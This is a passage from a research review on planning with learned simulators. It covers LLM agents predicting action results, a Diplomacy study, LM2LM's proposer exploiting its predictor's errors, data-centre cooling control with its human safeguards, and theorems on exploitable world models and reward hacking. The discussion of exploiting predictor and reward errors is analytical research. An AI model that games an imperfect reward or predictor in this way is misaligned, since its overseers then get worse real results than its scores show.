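The physicians in the previous section saw a recommended dose and a few supporting figures. A language model that plans can also describe, in ordinary sentences, what it expects each step to do. This description is easier to read than a list of motor commands, but the model that chose the plan usually writes the description too, so both can contain the same mistakes.

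### Proposing, predicting and scoring

Agents of this kind work on websites, office software and games. Their simulator is a language model, which has learned from its training text how such things usually behave. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, point out that many actions on a computer are costly or impossible to undo, so trial and error is a poor way to choose between them. The agent instead repeats four steps:

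1. The language model proposes a few candidate actions, given the goal and the current screen.
2. For each candidate, the same model or another one writes what the screen would show afterwards. It can continue for several steps, which gives a rollout in words.
3. A model, again often the same one, scores each predicted result by how far it advances the goal.
4. The agent carries out the candidate with the highest score, or proposes it to a person.

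Mei and colleagues use the example of copying the screenshot 1.png from the desktop to the cursor's location. Suppose the cursor is between two paragraphs of an open document, and the agent considers two plans. The plans and scores here are illustrative. The first plan is to go to the desktop, copy the file, return to the document and paste. The model predicts that the picture will appear at the cursor, because pasting usually has that result, and scores the plan 9 out of 10. The second plan is to use the document's Insert Image command. The model's prediction of that menu is less certain and includes some searching for the right folder, and the model scores this plan 7.

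The agent chooses to copy and paste, and predicts the result by assuming that the cursor will stay where it was while the agent clicks elsewhere. If the cursor moves, the picture ends up in the wrong place or isn't inserted, but the score doesn't account for this. A person asked to approve the plan would read a description of a finished document. In Mei and colleagues' example, the agent that relied on the model's own knowledge lost the cursor's position and got stuck. When it could consult a tutorial, it used Insert Image and kept the cursor's position.

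Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, recorded the scores that a small Llama model gave to possible actions in a similar failure. The model was playing ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and had to examine a CD under a desk lamp. The agent was standing at a garbage can and had just seen the CD there. Without predictions, the model gave the correct action, taking the CD, a score of 7.34 on a scale from 1 to 9. It gave 6.82 to going to the garbage can, which does nothing in the game because the agent is already there. The model then predicted that it would arrive at the garbage can and find the CD, and the score for going there rose to 7.47, enough to outrank taking the CD. When the researchers replaced the prediction with the game's true response, the score fell to 5.04.

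### Plans replayed in the Diplomacy engine

A document mostly stays as the agent left it, but in many tasks other people act too. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. They write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect together. A program called the engine applies the rules exactly, so the researchers could check any plan.

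The language model only predicted the next board. DipNet, an existing program trained to imitate human players, chose the orders for the agent and its six opponents. The researchers simulated ten phases of the game from each of 500 starting boards, using the language model to predict each new board. They then replayed the agent's orders from the simulation in the game engine, where the opponents chose new orders based on the actual board. The agent succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with.

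In one version of the test, the language model received every player's orders before predicting the board. In the other, it received only the agent's orders, as it would in a real game, and had to guess the rest. The two Qwen models had trained on 20,000 examples from human games, while the two GPT-6 models had only instructions:

| Language model | All orders known: success in the model | All orders known: success when replayed | Only own orders known: success in the model | Only own orders known: success when replayed |
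|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.8% | 50.8% | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6% | 50.6% | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 41.0% | 41.4% | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.2% | 34.2% | 61.0% | 38.0% |

When the agent played directly in the engine, it succeeded 65.0% of the time. With only the agent's orders, three of the four models therefore made its chances look much better than they were, and about twice as good as the replayed plans turned out to be. At most about half of the plans that succeeded inside those three models can also have succeeded in the engine. (GPT-6 Luna's low score with all orders known arose partly because it often produced invalid boards, which counted as failures.)

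But the drop from 65% to about 41% overstates the harm done by not knowing the opponents' moves. An agent playing in the engine sees the real board before each order, while a replayed plan is a fixed list that can't adapt. The plans that the Qwen models made knowing all the orders were also fixed, and they succeeded about 51% of the time. The further fall of eight to ten points is a better estimate of the harm.

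This replay also involved no search, because DipNet chose its orders without comparing predicted results. The language models were therefore overrating ordinary plans, much as the Doom copy at its lowest temperature overrated every policy.

### Why the missing moves made plans look better

The Qwen models had learned the rules of Diplomacy well but not how to anticipate opponents. The larger model predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when given every player's orders, but 20.8% of the time when given only the agent's. In movement phases, where units attack and block one another, those figures were 30.8% and 1.8%. A baseline that carried out the agent's orders and left all other units in place was right 1.9% of the time. Training on 16 times as much data raised the model's overall accuracy with all orders known to 93.8%, but its accuracy in movement phases without the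 opponents' orders was still only 1.9%.

Ignorance of the opponents could make a plan look worse as often as better. One likely reason for the optimism is that each model output a single board, built from its most probable guesses. Suppose an opponent has a 25% chance of attacking one of the agent's supply centres in each round. No attack is the most probable outcome of every round, so a five-round prediction contains no attacks, although the real chance of at least one is 76%. This explanation is an inference from the set-up, but it fits the advice of Ni and colleagues that agents should plan against a range of possible opponents' moves, as a single prediction leaves out most of them.

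The same study also tested an agent that does search. At each movement phase, DipNet supplied up to ten sets of orders, the language model predicted the board after each, and the agent chose the set with the best predicted position. When the model was given the opponents' orders, the agent captured more centres as it considered more candidates, and the best-trained small model did almost as well as the engine. Without those orders, choosing among candidates gained almost nothing. As the researchers increased the number of candidates to 32, the predicted gain of the chosen set kept growing but its real gain did not. This is the optimizer's curse described in the first section, with predicted boards in place of noisy estimates.

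Part of the noise arose because the models assumed different moves by the opponents from one prediction to the next. The researchers changed the agent's orders in ways that made no difference to the next board when run through the engine. Given only the agent's orders, the two Qwen models still predicted a difference in 52% and 60% of these cases. When they were also given the opponents' orders, the rates fell to 33% and 29%. An agent that compares two plans in this way may therefore prefer one only because the model assumed less hostile moves by the opponents when predicting its result.

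All the opponents in these tests followed one fixed program, so success rates against people could differ. The result also held for a stronger version of the agent, whose plans succeeded 85.2% of the time inside the smaller Qwen model but 46.4% of the time when replayed.

### Long procedures and unknown starting points

Mei and colleagues conclude that language models predict single steps well but lose accuracy over long procedures. They tested Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. In 77% to 86% of cases, the models correctly picked which of two screens would follow an action. When the models planned whole tasks, an automated judge found that only 50% to 65% of their plans matched the documented procedure.

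These are different tasks, and guessing would score 50% on the first, so the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy falls with each extra step. Giving the models relevant tutorials raised the planning scores to between 85% and 95%. That suggests they mainly lacked facts about particular programs, although the judge's reference procedures also came from tutorials, which made the second test easier. An agent that looked up tutorials before predicting achieved relative improvements of up to 23.4% and 16.3% over the comparison methods on subsets of two benchmarks of real computer tasks.

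The Diplomacy study gives a more direct measure of how errors build up. Ni and colleagues scored how accurately the larger Qwen model predicted the positions of individual units on the fifth board of a sequence. With only the agent's orders, the model scored 86.5 out of 100 if it had received the correct fourth board and 55.4 if it had to build on its own predictions. With everyone's orders, the scores were 97.9 and 94.1, so predicting a longer sequence did little harm by itself when the model had the information it needed.

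A rollout can also be wrong from the start if the agent is mistaken about the present. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a car about to change lanes without knowing whether another car is in its blind spot. Simulated futures may show a smooth lane change because the simulator has left the blind spot empty. Even if each simulation independently includes a car there with the correct probability of 10%, five simulations will all show a clear lane 59% of the time. The agent should look first, but predicting what happens after the lane change gives it little reason to do so.

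The researchers therefore let agents ask what is known about the current state as well as what an action would do. In ALFWorld, for example, an agent can ask where an object is and receive a list of possible places, with the most likely first. This information improved performance in text games, but the researchers wrote the rules for tracking it by hand, which would be much harder for the web. Asking where a file is before planning to open it would prevent the same kind of error on a computer.

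### Agents that misuse an accurate simulator

Accurate predictions help only if the agent uses them well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families try out actions in a simulator before taking them. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes in Sokoban. The simulator was an exact copy of the task environment, so it made no errors.

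Most models still did slightly worse on average with the simulator, except GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Some models called it in fewer than 1% of cases, and within the GPT family, larger models called it less often than smaller ones. When agents did use it, they misused its output about 15% of the time, for example by looking at only one possible future or overriding the result with their own reasoning.

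These models are no longer current, and later ones may use such tools better. But the experiment separates two faults that look the same if you see only the failed plan. The simulator may have predicted the wrong result, or the agent may have sent it the wrong query or ignored its prediction. Improving the simulator's accuracy fixes only the first of these faults.

### When imagined results help

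Simulation has also clearly helped agents. According to Chen and Chen, an agent called WebDreamer raised the success rate of a GPT-4o web agent from 26% to 37% by predicting the result of each candidate action. They wanted to know whether the predictions themselves caused such gains. Earlier tests had removed the predictions, but this also removed a description of each candidate action, which might be useful even if the prediction is wrong.

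One study took 1,590 decisions in ALFWorld, each with four candidate actions, and changed only the note attached to each candidate. When the note gave the action's true result, accuracy rose by 8 to 11 percentage points for all three models tested. When the note gave the model's own prediction, accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +0.1 points. Swapping the predictions between candidates lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points, so the notes did affect the models' choices.

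The models' own predictions added nothing because they contained little information that the models hadn't already used. The small Llama model described 86% of impossible actions as if they had worked. Two larger models made that mistake about a quarter of the time, but they rarely chose impossible actions even without a prediction. The small model's accuracy did rise by 5 points when it read predictions from one of the larger, more knowledgeable models.

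Over whole games the picture changed. These are the success rates on 134 games of one of the two larger models, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters:

| Note attached to each candidate | Games completed |
|---|---|
| None | 81.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 90.3% |
| The true result | 88.8% |
| What the agent last saw at that place | 87.3% |
| The model's predictions, swapped between candidates | 76.1% |

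A reminder of past observations, without predictions, produced two thirds of the gain. The predictions seem to have helped largely as a memory aid, since they repeated what the agent had already seen and reduced return visits. They also included some reasonable guesses about where objects tend to be. When the agent followed a prediction that the object it needed was in an unvisited place, the object was there 32% of the time, compared with 16% for first visits without predictions. The gain was less convincing for the third model, Gemma. Predictions raised its success rate from 70.9% to 76.9%, but it completed 77.6% of games when it took its first choice of action without scoring any candidates.

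An agent's success rate can therefore improve even though most of its specific predictions are false. An agent with a good record could badly mislead a person who takes a prediction such as "the file is in the downloads folder" as evidence for the plan.

In other tasks, the content of the predictions matters. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a model that draws each predicted state as a picture and reasons about the pictures in words. In Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable, the model solved 40% of puzzles with four boxes while seeing the real board only once every five moves. A version trained to output moves without pictures solved 2%. Replacing the imagined pictures with blank ones cut the score from 40% to 1%. Replacing them with the true pictures raised it only to 43%.

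The result probably differs from ALFWorld's because the Sokoban agent had more to keep track of. It had to follow several boxes over five moves, and drawing the board recorded their positions. The household agent in ALFWorld received a real observation after every action.

Predictions can also be used as training data. Ni and colleagues trained small Diplomacy players to copy the agent's orders from successful games. Players trained on 1,000 real games succeeded 47.5% of the time. Adding 1,000 imagined games raised this to 53.5%, while adding 1,000 more real games instead raised it to 54.0%. Players trained on 2,000 imagined games alone also succeeded 47.5% of the time. The model that produced the imagined games knew only the agent's orders, so its predictions were moderately wrong, but they were still useful for training.

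### How often predicted success comes true

An agent's forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, the plans it gives an 80% chance of success work 80% of the time. Most of the experiments above recorded only whether the model predicted success or failure, but that is enough to compare the predicted success rate with the actual one.

In *Train an Imaginative Agent*, a language model underestimated how often its first plans for hard Sokoban puzzles would fail. Before the model had learned from its own results, in episodes where it compared two plans, it predicted failure for 32% to 58% of its first plans, depending on the type of puzzle, but 61% to 85% of those plans failed. In one episode partway through later training, the model wrote that "this plan succeeds; all boxes reach their targets in 9 moves", but the plan failed.

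That training rewarded the model only for solving the real puzzle, and it taught the model to imagine another plan when it expected the first to fail. By the end, at least 95% of the plans it rejected for this reason did fail. Its approvals were less reliable. In 277 of 400 test episodes, it went ahead with its first plan without considering another. Only 164 of the 400 episodes succeeded, so at least 113 of those 277 plans failed. Someone who receives the agent's proposals sees only the plans it approved, so its accuracy in rejecting plans is weak evidence that the proposals will work.

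In a separate test, Ni and colleagues asked models to estimate the probability that a price on Polymarket, where people bet on future events, would be unchanged after five minutes, an hour or a day. The GPT-6 models overestimated this probability, and the error grew with the length of time. A small Qwen model trained on recorded trades over all three periods gave probabilities that matched the observed frequencies.

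Training on real outcomes can therefore correct a model's forecasts on average. But these forecasts were about a market, not the model's own plans. An agent that picks the plan with the best forecast would also still be subject to the optimizer's curse.

### Predicted results of research experiments

An AI agent that proposes research particularly needs cheap predictions, because real experiments can be very expensive. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to suggest changes to how other language models are built and trained. Testing one suggestion means training a model, which takes about 45 hours on a high-end chip in one of their examples. A typical training run for the model that makes the suggestions needs 25,600 of them, and testing them all this way would cost over $16 million.

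In LM2LM, one language model makes suggestions and a second, GPT-6 Sol, predicts how much each would help. GPT-6 Sol's prompt includes the results of 100 real experiments. The first model then learns to make suggestions with high predicted gains, so it can learn to exploit GPT-6 Sol's errors.

With only those 100 results, the predictor became less accurate as training went on. It identified the better of two suggestions 72% of the time early in training but only 37% of the time by the end, which is worse than chance. For example, it predicted that one change to the training procedure of the NanoChat model family would gain between 0.7 and 1.25 on the reward scale, but the change actually lost 1.46. The proposer kept suggesting this change, which rose from 30% to 79% of the suggestions for NanoChat.

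LM2LM therefore pauses training three times to run real experiments, about 100 in total, on the suggestions with the highest predicted gains, and adds the results to the predictor's prompt. After the first round, the share of suggestions that included the NanoChat change fell to 8%.

Testing the top-rated suggestions is efficient because they tend to include the largest overestimates. Suppose 100 ideas are all worth 0, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 2.5. Testing ten ideas at random will miss the top-rated one nine times out of ten, so the highest remaining prediction will usually stay close to 2.5. Testing the ten top-rated ideas will expose overestimates averaging about 1.7 and lower the highest remaining prediction to about 1.25. A proposer that trains on the predictions then has much less to gain from the predictor's errors.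 The results may also correct predictions for similar, untested ideas.

Lin and colleagues compared the two choices by actually running the final suggestions on new tasks. With conventional language models, testing top-rated suggestions led to an average improvement of 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, a measure of prediction error. Testing the same number at random led to an improvement of 10.84. Another version, which received 100 extra results from a prepared library of ideas at the start and ran no tests during training, reached 14.76. There is no obvious reason why random tests of the proposer's own ideas should help less than results from a library, so the size of these differences may be partly due to chance.

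There is stronger evidence that corrections keep the predictor usable. At the end of training, the predictor still picked the better of two suggestions 61% of the time with corrections, compared with 37% without them. The 27-billion-parameter proposer also outperformed GPT-6 Sol itself, whose suggestions brought an average improvement of 6.15 even with 300 real results in its prompt.

However, 39% of the trained proposer's suggestions for conventional models made them worse. Testing only top-rated ideas also leaves underestimates uncorrected, because a good idea that the predictor underrates won't be tested.

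## Cooling recommendations for data-centre operators

Lin and colleagues had to run expensive experiments to find out where their predictor was wrong. Data-centre operators can find such errors during routine operation at almost no extra cost, because sensors show within minutes how a new cooling setting has affected temperatures and energy use. In 2016, Google began using neural networks to recommend settings to its operators, and two years later it announced that its AI was controlling the cooling equipment directly.

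### From advice to direct control

A large data centre removes heat with pumps, cooling towers and chillers, which are machines that refrigerate water. Operators choose setpoints, such as a target water temperature, and ordinary controllers adjust the equipment to meet them. Google's 2014 post *Better data centers through machine learning* describes how the engineer Jim Gao began building models to predict a site's efficiency from its daily operating data.

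*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the system that grew out of this work. One ensemble of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could check whether a recommended setting would keep the data centre within its operating limits.

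Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some new practices, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines, but found that the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out. They asked whether Google could achieve similar savings without the manual work.

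In the next version, the AI reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and sends its chosen settings straight to the plant. That allows up to 288 decisions a day, far more than a person could examine carefully. The operators now supervise the system and can end AI control at any time. Google removed the approval step to save labour, and Gamble and Gao give no evidence on whether the operators' vetting had caught mistakes.

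### How the search works

Google has published few technical details, but Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a closely related system called BCOOLER. With the building-controls company Trane, they used it to run the chiller plants of a university and of a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, BCOOLER goes through these steps:

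1. Read 50 values that describe the state of the plant.
2. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. All of them respect fixed limits, and most are close to the current settings.
3. For each combination, have ten neural networks predict the average power use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest level that each of 24 sensor readings will reach.
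4. Remove a combination if any of these readings would break a limit after adding a safety margin of one standard deviation of the networks' predictions.
5. Add one standard deviation to the predicted power use as well, and choose the combination with the lowest total.

Suppose the water must stay below 45°F (7°C) and three candidates remain. The numbers are illustrative:

| Candidate | Predicted peak temperature | Predicted power | Outcome |
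|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.4 ± 0.2°F | 500 ± 10 kW | Scores 510 and wins |
| B | 44.2 ± 1.0°F | 470 ± 10 kW | Removed, since 45.2 is over the limit |
| C | 44.0 ± 0.3°F | 480 ± 40 kW | Scores 520 |

A planner that used only the average predictions would have chosen B. (The section on recorded data covers the mathematics of such penalties.) Google's 2018 system also eliminates low-confidence actions before choosing. For the 2016 recommendations, Evans and Gao mention only the check against predicted temperature and pressure.

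One standard deviation is a small margin for a search of this size. In the first section's example of equally good plans, the winner among 100,000 would be overrated by about 4.4 standard deviations. BCOOLER probably overrates its winner by much less, since many of its candidates differ only slightly and share most of their errors.

In one decision out of 20, BCOOLER deliberately favours settings whose power use is uncertain and picks at random among the promising candidates. This gives the networks data on settings they have rarely been trained on. The limits on sensor readings still apply.

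### Limits, local checks and fallback

After the filter, the second safeguard is a set of limits defined by the people who run the plant. Trane and the building managers gave BCOOLER 59 limits on its settings and 24 on sensor readings. BCOOLER can guarantee that it meets the limits on settings because it never proposes anything outside them. It can only predict whether the readings will stay within their limits, so a wrong prediction can lead to a breach.

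A second check happens on site, where Google's data centres compare each instruction from the cloud with the local control system's limits before applying it. In the two buildings, the local system could also modify a setting before passing it to the equipment. This check still works when the networks are wrong, but it will not stop a safe setting that wastes energy.

If these measures fail, the plant returns to the fixed rules that normally run it. At Google this happens automatically when the AI violates a safety constraint, and the handover is gradual. The fixed rules took over from BCOOLER if it broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or could not find an acceptable setting. Trane and the researchers could also switch BCOOLER off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand.

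### Energy savings and their baselines

The published savings rest on quite different comparisons:

| System | Compared with | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recommendations, 2016 | The same site with recommendations off; the published graph shows one typical day | 40% of cooling energy |
| Google's direct control, 2018 | Past performance, before AI control | 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later, in energy per unit of cooling |
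| BCOOLER, university | Ordinary controller on alternate days for three months | 9% of the plant's energy |
| BCOOLER, mixed-use complex | Ordinary controller on alternate days for three months | 13% of the plant's energy |

Cooling is only part of a data centre's overhead, so the 40% saving in cooling reduced total overhead by 15%. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives the company's average PUE in 2025 as 1.09, against an industry average of 1.54. A 15% cut in overhead would save about 1% of a site's electricity at a PUE of 1.09 and 5% at 1.54.

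The 2018 comparison with past performance is weaker, because weather and equipment also change over time. The graph shows a trailing twelve-month average for a system that had been running for only months. If that average included months before launch, part of the apparent improvement came from those months dropping out of it. Gamble and Gao also note that they deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings.

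Luo and colleagues made the most careful comparison. They discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. They had tuned the ordinary controller beforehand, so the savings at a typical plant might be larger. But they kept fixing BCOOLER's software during the trial, and BCOOLER saved less when hot weather or heavy demand pushed the equipment close to its maximum.

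### Networks that took no account of the settings

No accurate simulator of the two plants existed, so BCOOLER's networks had to be trained on recorded data. The recordings covered less than a year, and the ordinary controller had kept many settings constant throughout. Early networks often predicted the same energy use whatever the settings were. They still scored well on accuracy because the settings hardly varied, so the plant's state was enough to predict energy use. Park and colleagues had a similar problem with sepsis records, where including the doses barely improved the predictions.

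Ensemble disagreement would probably have missed this fault, as it missed the slippery floor in Khan and Šiljak's test. Luo and colleagues found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers instead of one uses more energy when the cooling load is low and less when it is high, but the early networks predicted the same energy use either way. The team collected a few dozen such relationships to test, and a new model's average score on these tests became the main criterion for deploying it.

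To improve that score, they cut the sensor inputs from 176 to 50 and used different inputs for different predictions. This sometimes made the networks less accurate on the recorded data, but the team accepted that to better predict the effect of each setting.

The networks still did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use. The team then discarded the ordinary controller's recordings and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, which were more varied but only about a tenth as numerous. Only about 300 new records came in each day, and the building managers expected BCOOLER to match the ordinary controller within a few weeks.

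### Three hours of random settings

Four years earlier, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues had shown that a short period of deliberate variation can be very useful. They controlled the fans and water valves on the server floor of a large data centre. Their linear model predicted each temperature and air pressure as a weighted sum of recent nearby readings and settings. To train it, they let every fan and valve drift at random for three hours within a safe range, with a cap on the size of each change. The controller then used model predictive control, replanning every 30 seconds.

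They tested the same controller with three sets of training data, for about a day each. The costs below cover periods when temperature and pressure were close to their targets:

| Training data | Average cost of control |
|---|---|
| Three hours of random variation | 110.2 |
| One week of ordinary operation | 117.9 |
| Three hours of the settings that the controller rated best | 140.4 |

The last row complicates the lesson from BCOOLER. Data from a planner's own choices can be poor for training if the planner only tries the actions it rates best. BCOOLER's data may have been more useful partly because BCOOLER deliberately explored other actions.

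With the same targets as the existing controllers, the linear model's controller lowered the measure it was minimising by 18% but saved only 6% in money. The saving rose to about 9% when it directly regulated the temperature of the air reaching the servers. The existing controllers were cheaper when the incoming water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded. Lazic and colleagues caution that measuring the savings precisely would take longer experiments.

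### Rules that people had to add

BCOOLER's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, but a chiller was not supposed to switch on or off more than once every two hours, so the team wrote rules to set the number of running chillers instead of using the networks. The team also didn't let BCOOLER control the order in which chillers start, because the effects of that order take weeks to appear.

The limits also had to be corrected. Building managers could easily say whether a given situation was unacceptable, but they had never needed to list every limit in advance. Some limits conflicted, which occasionally left BCOOLER with no setting to choose from. Others ruled out settings that the ordinary controller was already using, and Trane helped to relax them.

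Such a rule can also block good advice. In one case, the water in a shared pipe had to stay at or below 45°F, and a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the pipe. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F. An operator who saw only the 47°F setting might well have rejected it.

### Why cooling forgives mistakes

If BCOOLER overrates a setting, the plant wastes some energy for a few minutes, the meters record it, and the next day's networks train on the result. Most settings are easy to reverse, water and air warm up slowly enough for a controller to react, and engineers know which temperatures and pressures are safe. The AI Clinician's developers, by contrast, had to judge each treatment by whether the patient was alive 90 days later, and they could not try another dose on the same patient from the same starting point.

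Some cooling mistakes are hard to undo, because frequent large changes wear out equipment and overheating can damage servers. With BCOOLER, people kept control of the decisions with the longest-lasting effects, so its savings are weak evidence of how well a planner would handle such decisions.

### Cooling control in 2025 and 2026

Google has recently published little about its system. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) discusses data-centre efficiency and cooling without mentioning the system, so it is unclear how widely Google still uses it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the BCOOLER trials as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

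Other companies have continued to use AI both to control equipment and to advise operators. Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) reports that AI controls save 900 megawatt-hours a year at a Frankfurt data centre, and that Equinix is considering using them more widely. Gao co-founded Phaidra in 2019. *Semantic Blindness* (Singh and Levstik, 2026) presents two of Phaidra's products: agents that monitor and optimise equipment, and Prism, a language-model assistant that helps operators find and troubleshoot problems.

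*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% from a policy that learned offline and then ran in a working data centre. It also says that Lazic and colleagues criticised Google's 40% figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility, but the paper by Lazic and colleagues contains no such criticism. Evidence from real sites remains limited. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that this evidence has not kept up with the algorithms, and that researchers rarely connect a model's accuracy to the energy it saves.

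### Missing figures on rejected and wrong recommendations

Evans and Gao do not say how many of the 2016 recommendations operators rejected or changed, or how many turned out badly. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards but not how often any of them was triggered. Luo and colleagues are more open about failures. They report that BCOOLER kept sensor readings within limits about as often as the ordinary controller did and that it sometimes lost control of the plant, but not how often it lost control or how predicted savings compared with actual ones. Their trials were too short to show which of their fixes mattered.

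Without these figures, nobody can tell how much of the safety came from good predictions and how much from the checks around them. *LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulated test bed for liquid cooling, describes a planned stage that could supply some of the figures. The agent would run in shadow mode at a real data centre, as the AI Clinician was to do in hospitals, and its decisions would be logged. The logs would show how often the agent disagrees with the existing controller, but not directly which of the two is right, because the agent's settings would never take effect.

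## When a simulator ranks two plans in the wrong order

Cooling engineers can find a simulator's errors by running the plant and reading the meters. Someone who cannot test a plan first would like a guarantee that the plan the simulator ranks higher really is better. Theorists have worked out how accurate the simulator's predictions must be to guarantee this, but few simulators in the earlier sections could be shown to meet that standard.

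### From one-step errors to errors in a plan's value

In 2002, Kearns and Singh published the simulation lemma, which uses a simulator's error on single steps to bound its error for a whole plan. The bound depends on the one-step error δ and the effective horizon h. The one-step error is the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next state, across all states and actions. If a machine has a 3% chance of breaking at the next step and the simulator predicts 2%, the error for that state and action is 0.01. The effective horizon measures how far ahead the planner looks. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, h is the sum of these weights, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

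If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator has them right, the predicted return of any policy is wrong by at most

γδ / (1 − γ)², which equals h(h − 1)δ.

A longer horizon increases the possible error in two ways, because the plan has more steps at which the simulator can go wrong and each wrong step can affect more of the reward that follows.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the original formula is too pessimistic for long plans. It lets the simulator misplace another δ of the probability at every step, even when there is none left to misplace. They instead track the probability on which simulator and reality still agree. With an error of 0.01, at least 99% of this survives each step, which leaves at least 90% after ten steps and 37% after a hundred. Their limit is the original one divided by 1 + (h − 1)δ:

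| Effective horizon | Highest possible return | Largest error, original lemma | Largest error, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 200 | 200 | 398 | 133 |

No general formula can give a tighter limit on the simulator's error in estimating a policy's value, because there is a pair of worlds for which the error exactly equals the limit. The policy that the simulator ranks highest can be worse than the best policy by up to twice that limit, since the simulator may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the top-ranked one, each by the full limit.

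### A definition based on order

These limits concern the value of each plan, but a person choosing between two plans mainly needs to know which is better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation in terms of how the simulator ranks policies. For a given task and set of policies, a simulator is exploitable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, where π gets more reward in reality but π′ gets more in the simulator. Unlike the usual sense of the term, this definition applies even if no planner ever selects π′.

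Two kinds of simulator don't meet the definition. A trivial simulator gives every policy the same value. An equivalent simulator ranks all policies in the same order as their real values, even if its predictions are inaccurate. In one of the paper's examples, with three states and policies that differ in a single number, the simulator mixes the true probabilities with 30% guesswork. Its worst one-step error is 0.14, but it still ranks all the policies correctly.

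The main theorem is that every other simulator is exploitable if the set of policies includes at least one policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities.

### Why slight adjustments are enough

In a hypothetical example, a walking policy has two adjustable numbers, the probability of a long stride and the probability of leaning forward. In the real environment, raising the first by 0.01 adds 0.03 to the return, and raising the second by 0.01 adds 0.01. The simulator has the first effect right but doubles the second, to 0.02. It still correctly shows both changes as improvements.

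Lowering the first number by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.02 changes the real return by −0.03 + 0.02, a loss of 0.01, and the simulated return by −0.03 + 0.04, a gain of 0.01. The simulator therefore ranks the new policy above the old one, although the new one is worse.

The rates in this example form a gradient, which points in the direction of fastest improvement. Whenever the real and simulated gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises the simulated return and lowers the real one. To prevent this, the two gradients must point the same way at every policy that slight adjustments can reach.

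The rest of the proof shows that such a simulator must be equivalent to reality. A policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so if the gradients of the real and simulated returns line up throughout a small region, they line up everywhere. Any two policies with equal real returns are also connected by a path along which the real return stays constant. Because the gradients line up, the simulated return stays constant along that path too. Policies that tie in reality therefore tie in the simulator, and policies that do better in reality also do better in the simulator.

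### A one-way link to reward hacking

The argument only compares two ways of assigning values to policies, so it also works when the simulator is perfect but the reward function is wrong. It therefore reproduces the 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues that, on rich policy sets, every non-trivial reward function that doesn't rank policies correctly is open to reward hacking.

The paper also shows that any reversal caused by a wrong simulator could have come from a wrong reward. For the two reversed policies, we can define a new reward that values each action in each state according to how much more often the worse policy takes it there than the better one does. With this reward, the worse policy scores higher even in a perfect simulator. But this method works for any two policies with different returns, so we learn little about exploitation from it.

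However, an error in the reward function can reverse the order of two plans when no simulator error could. For example, suppose an agent should earn a point whenever it presses the left button, but its reward function mistakenly gives the point for pressing the right button. The agent would then rank "always right" above "always left". An error in the simulator couldn't cause this, because the reward depends only on which button the agent presses and not on what happens next.

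### Reversals that may not matter

The theorem shows that a reversal exists, but the reversal may be small, and a planner may never encounter it. In the walking example, the planner would lose 0.01. A simulator could misorder thousands of poor policies and still rank the best policy first.

The theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also applies to the set of all nearly optimal policies and to the set of all policies that almost always take the same action in a given state, so reversals can occur even among policies that a sensible planner would consider. This makes reversals harder to avoid, but not more harmful. If every policy in a set comes within 0.1 of the best real return, choosing the wrong one lowers the real return by at most 0.1.

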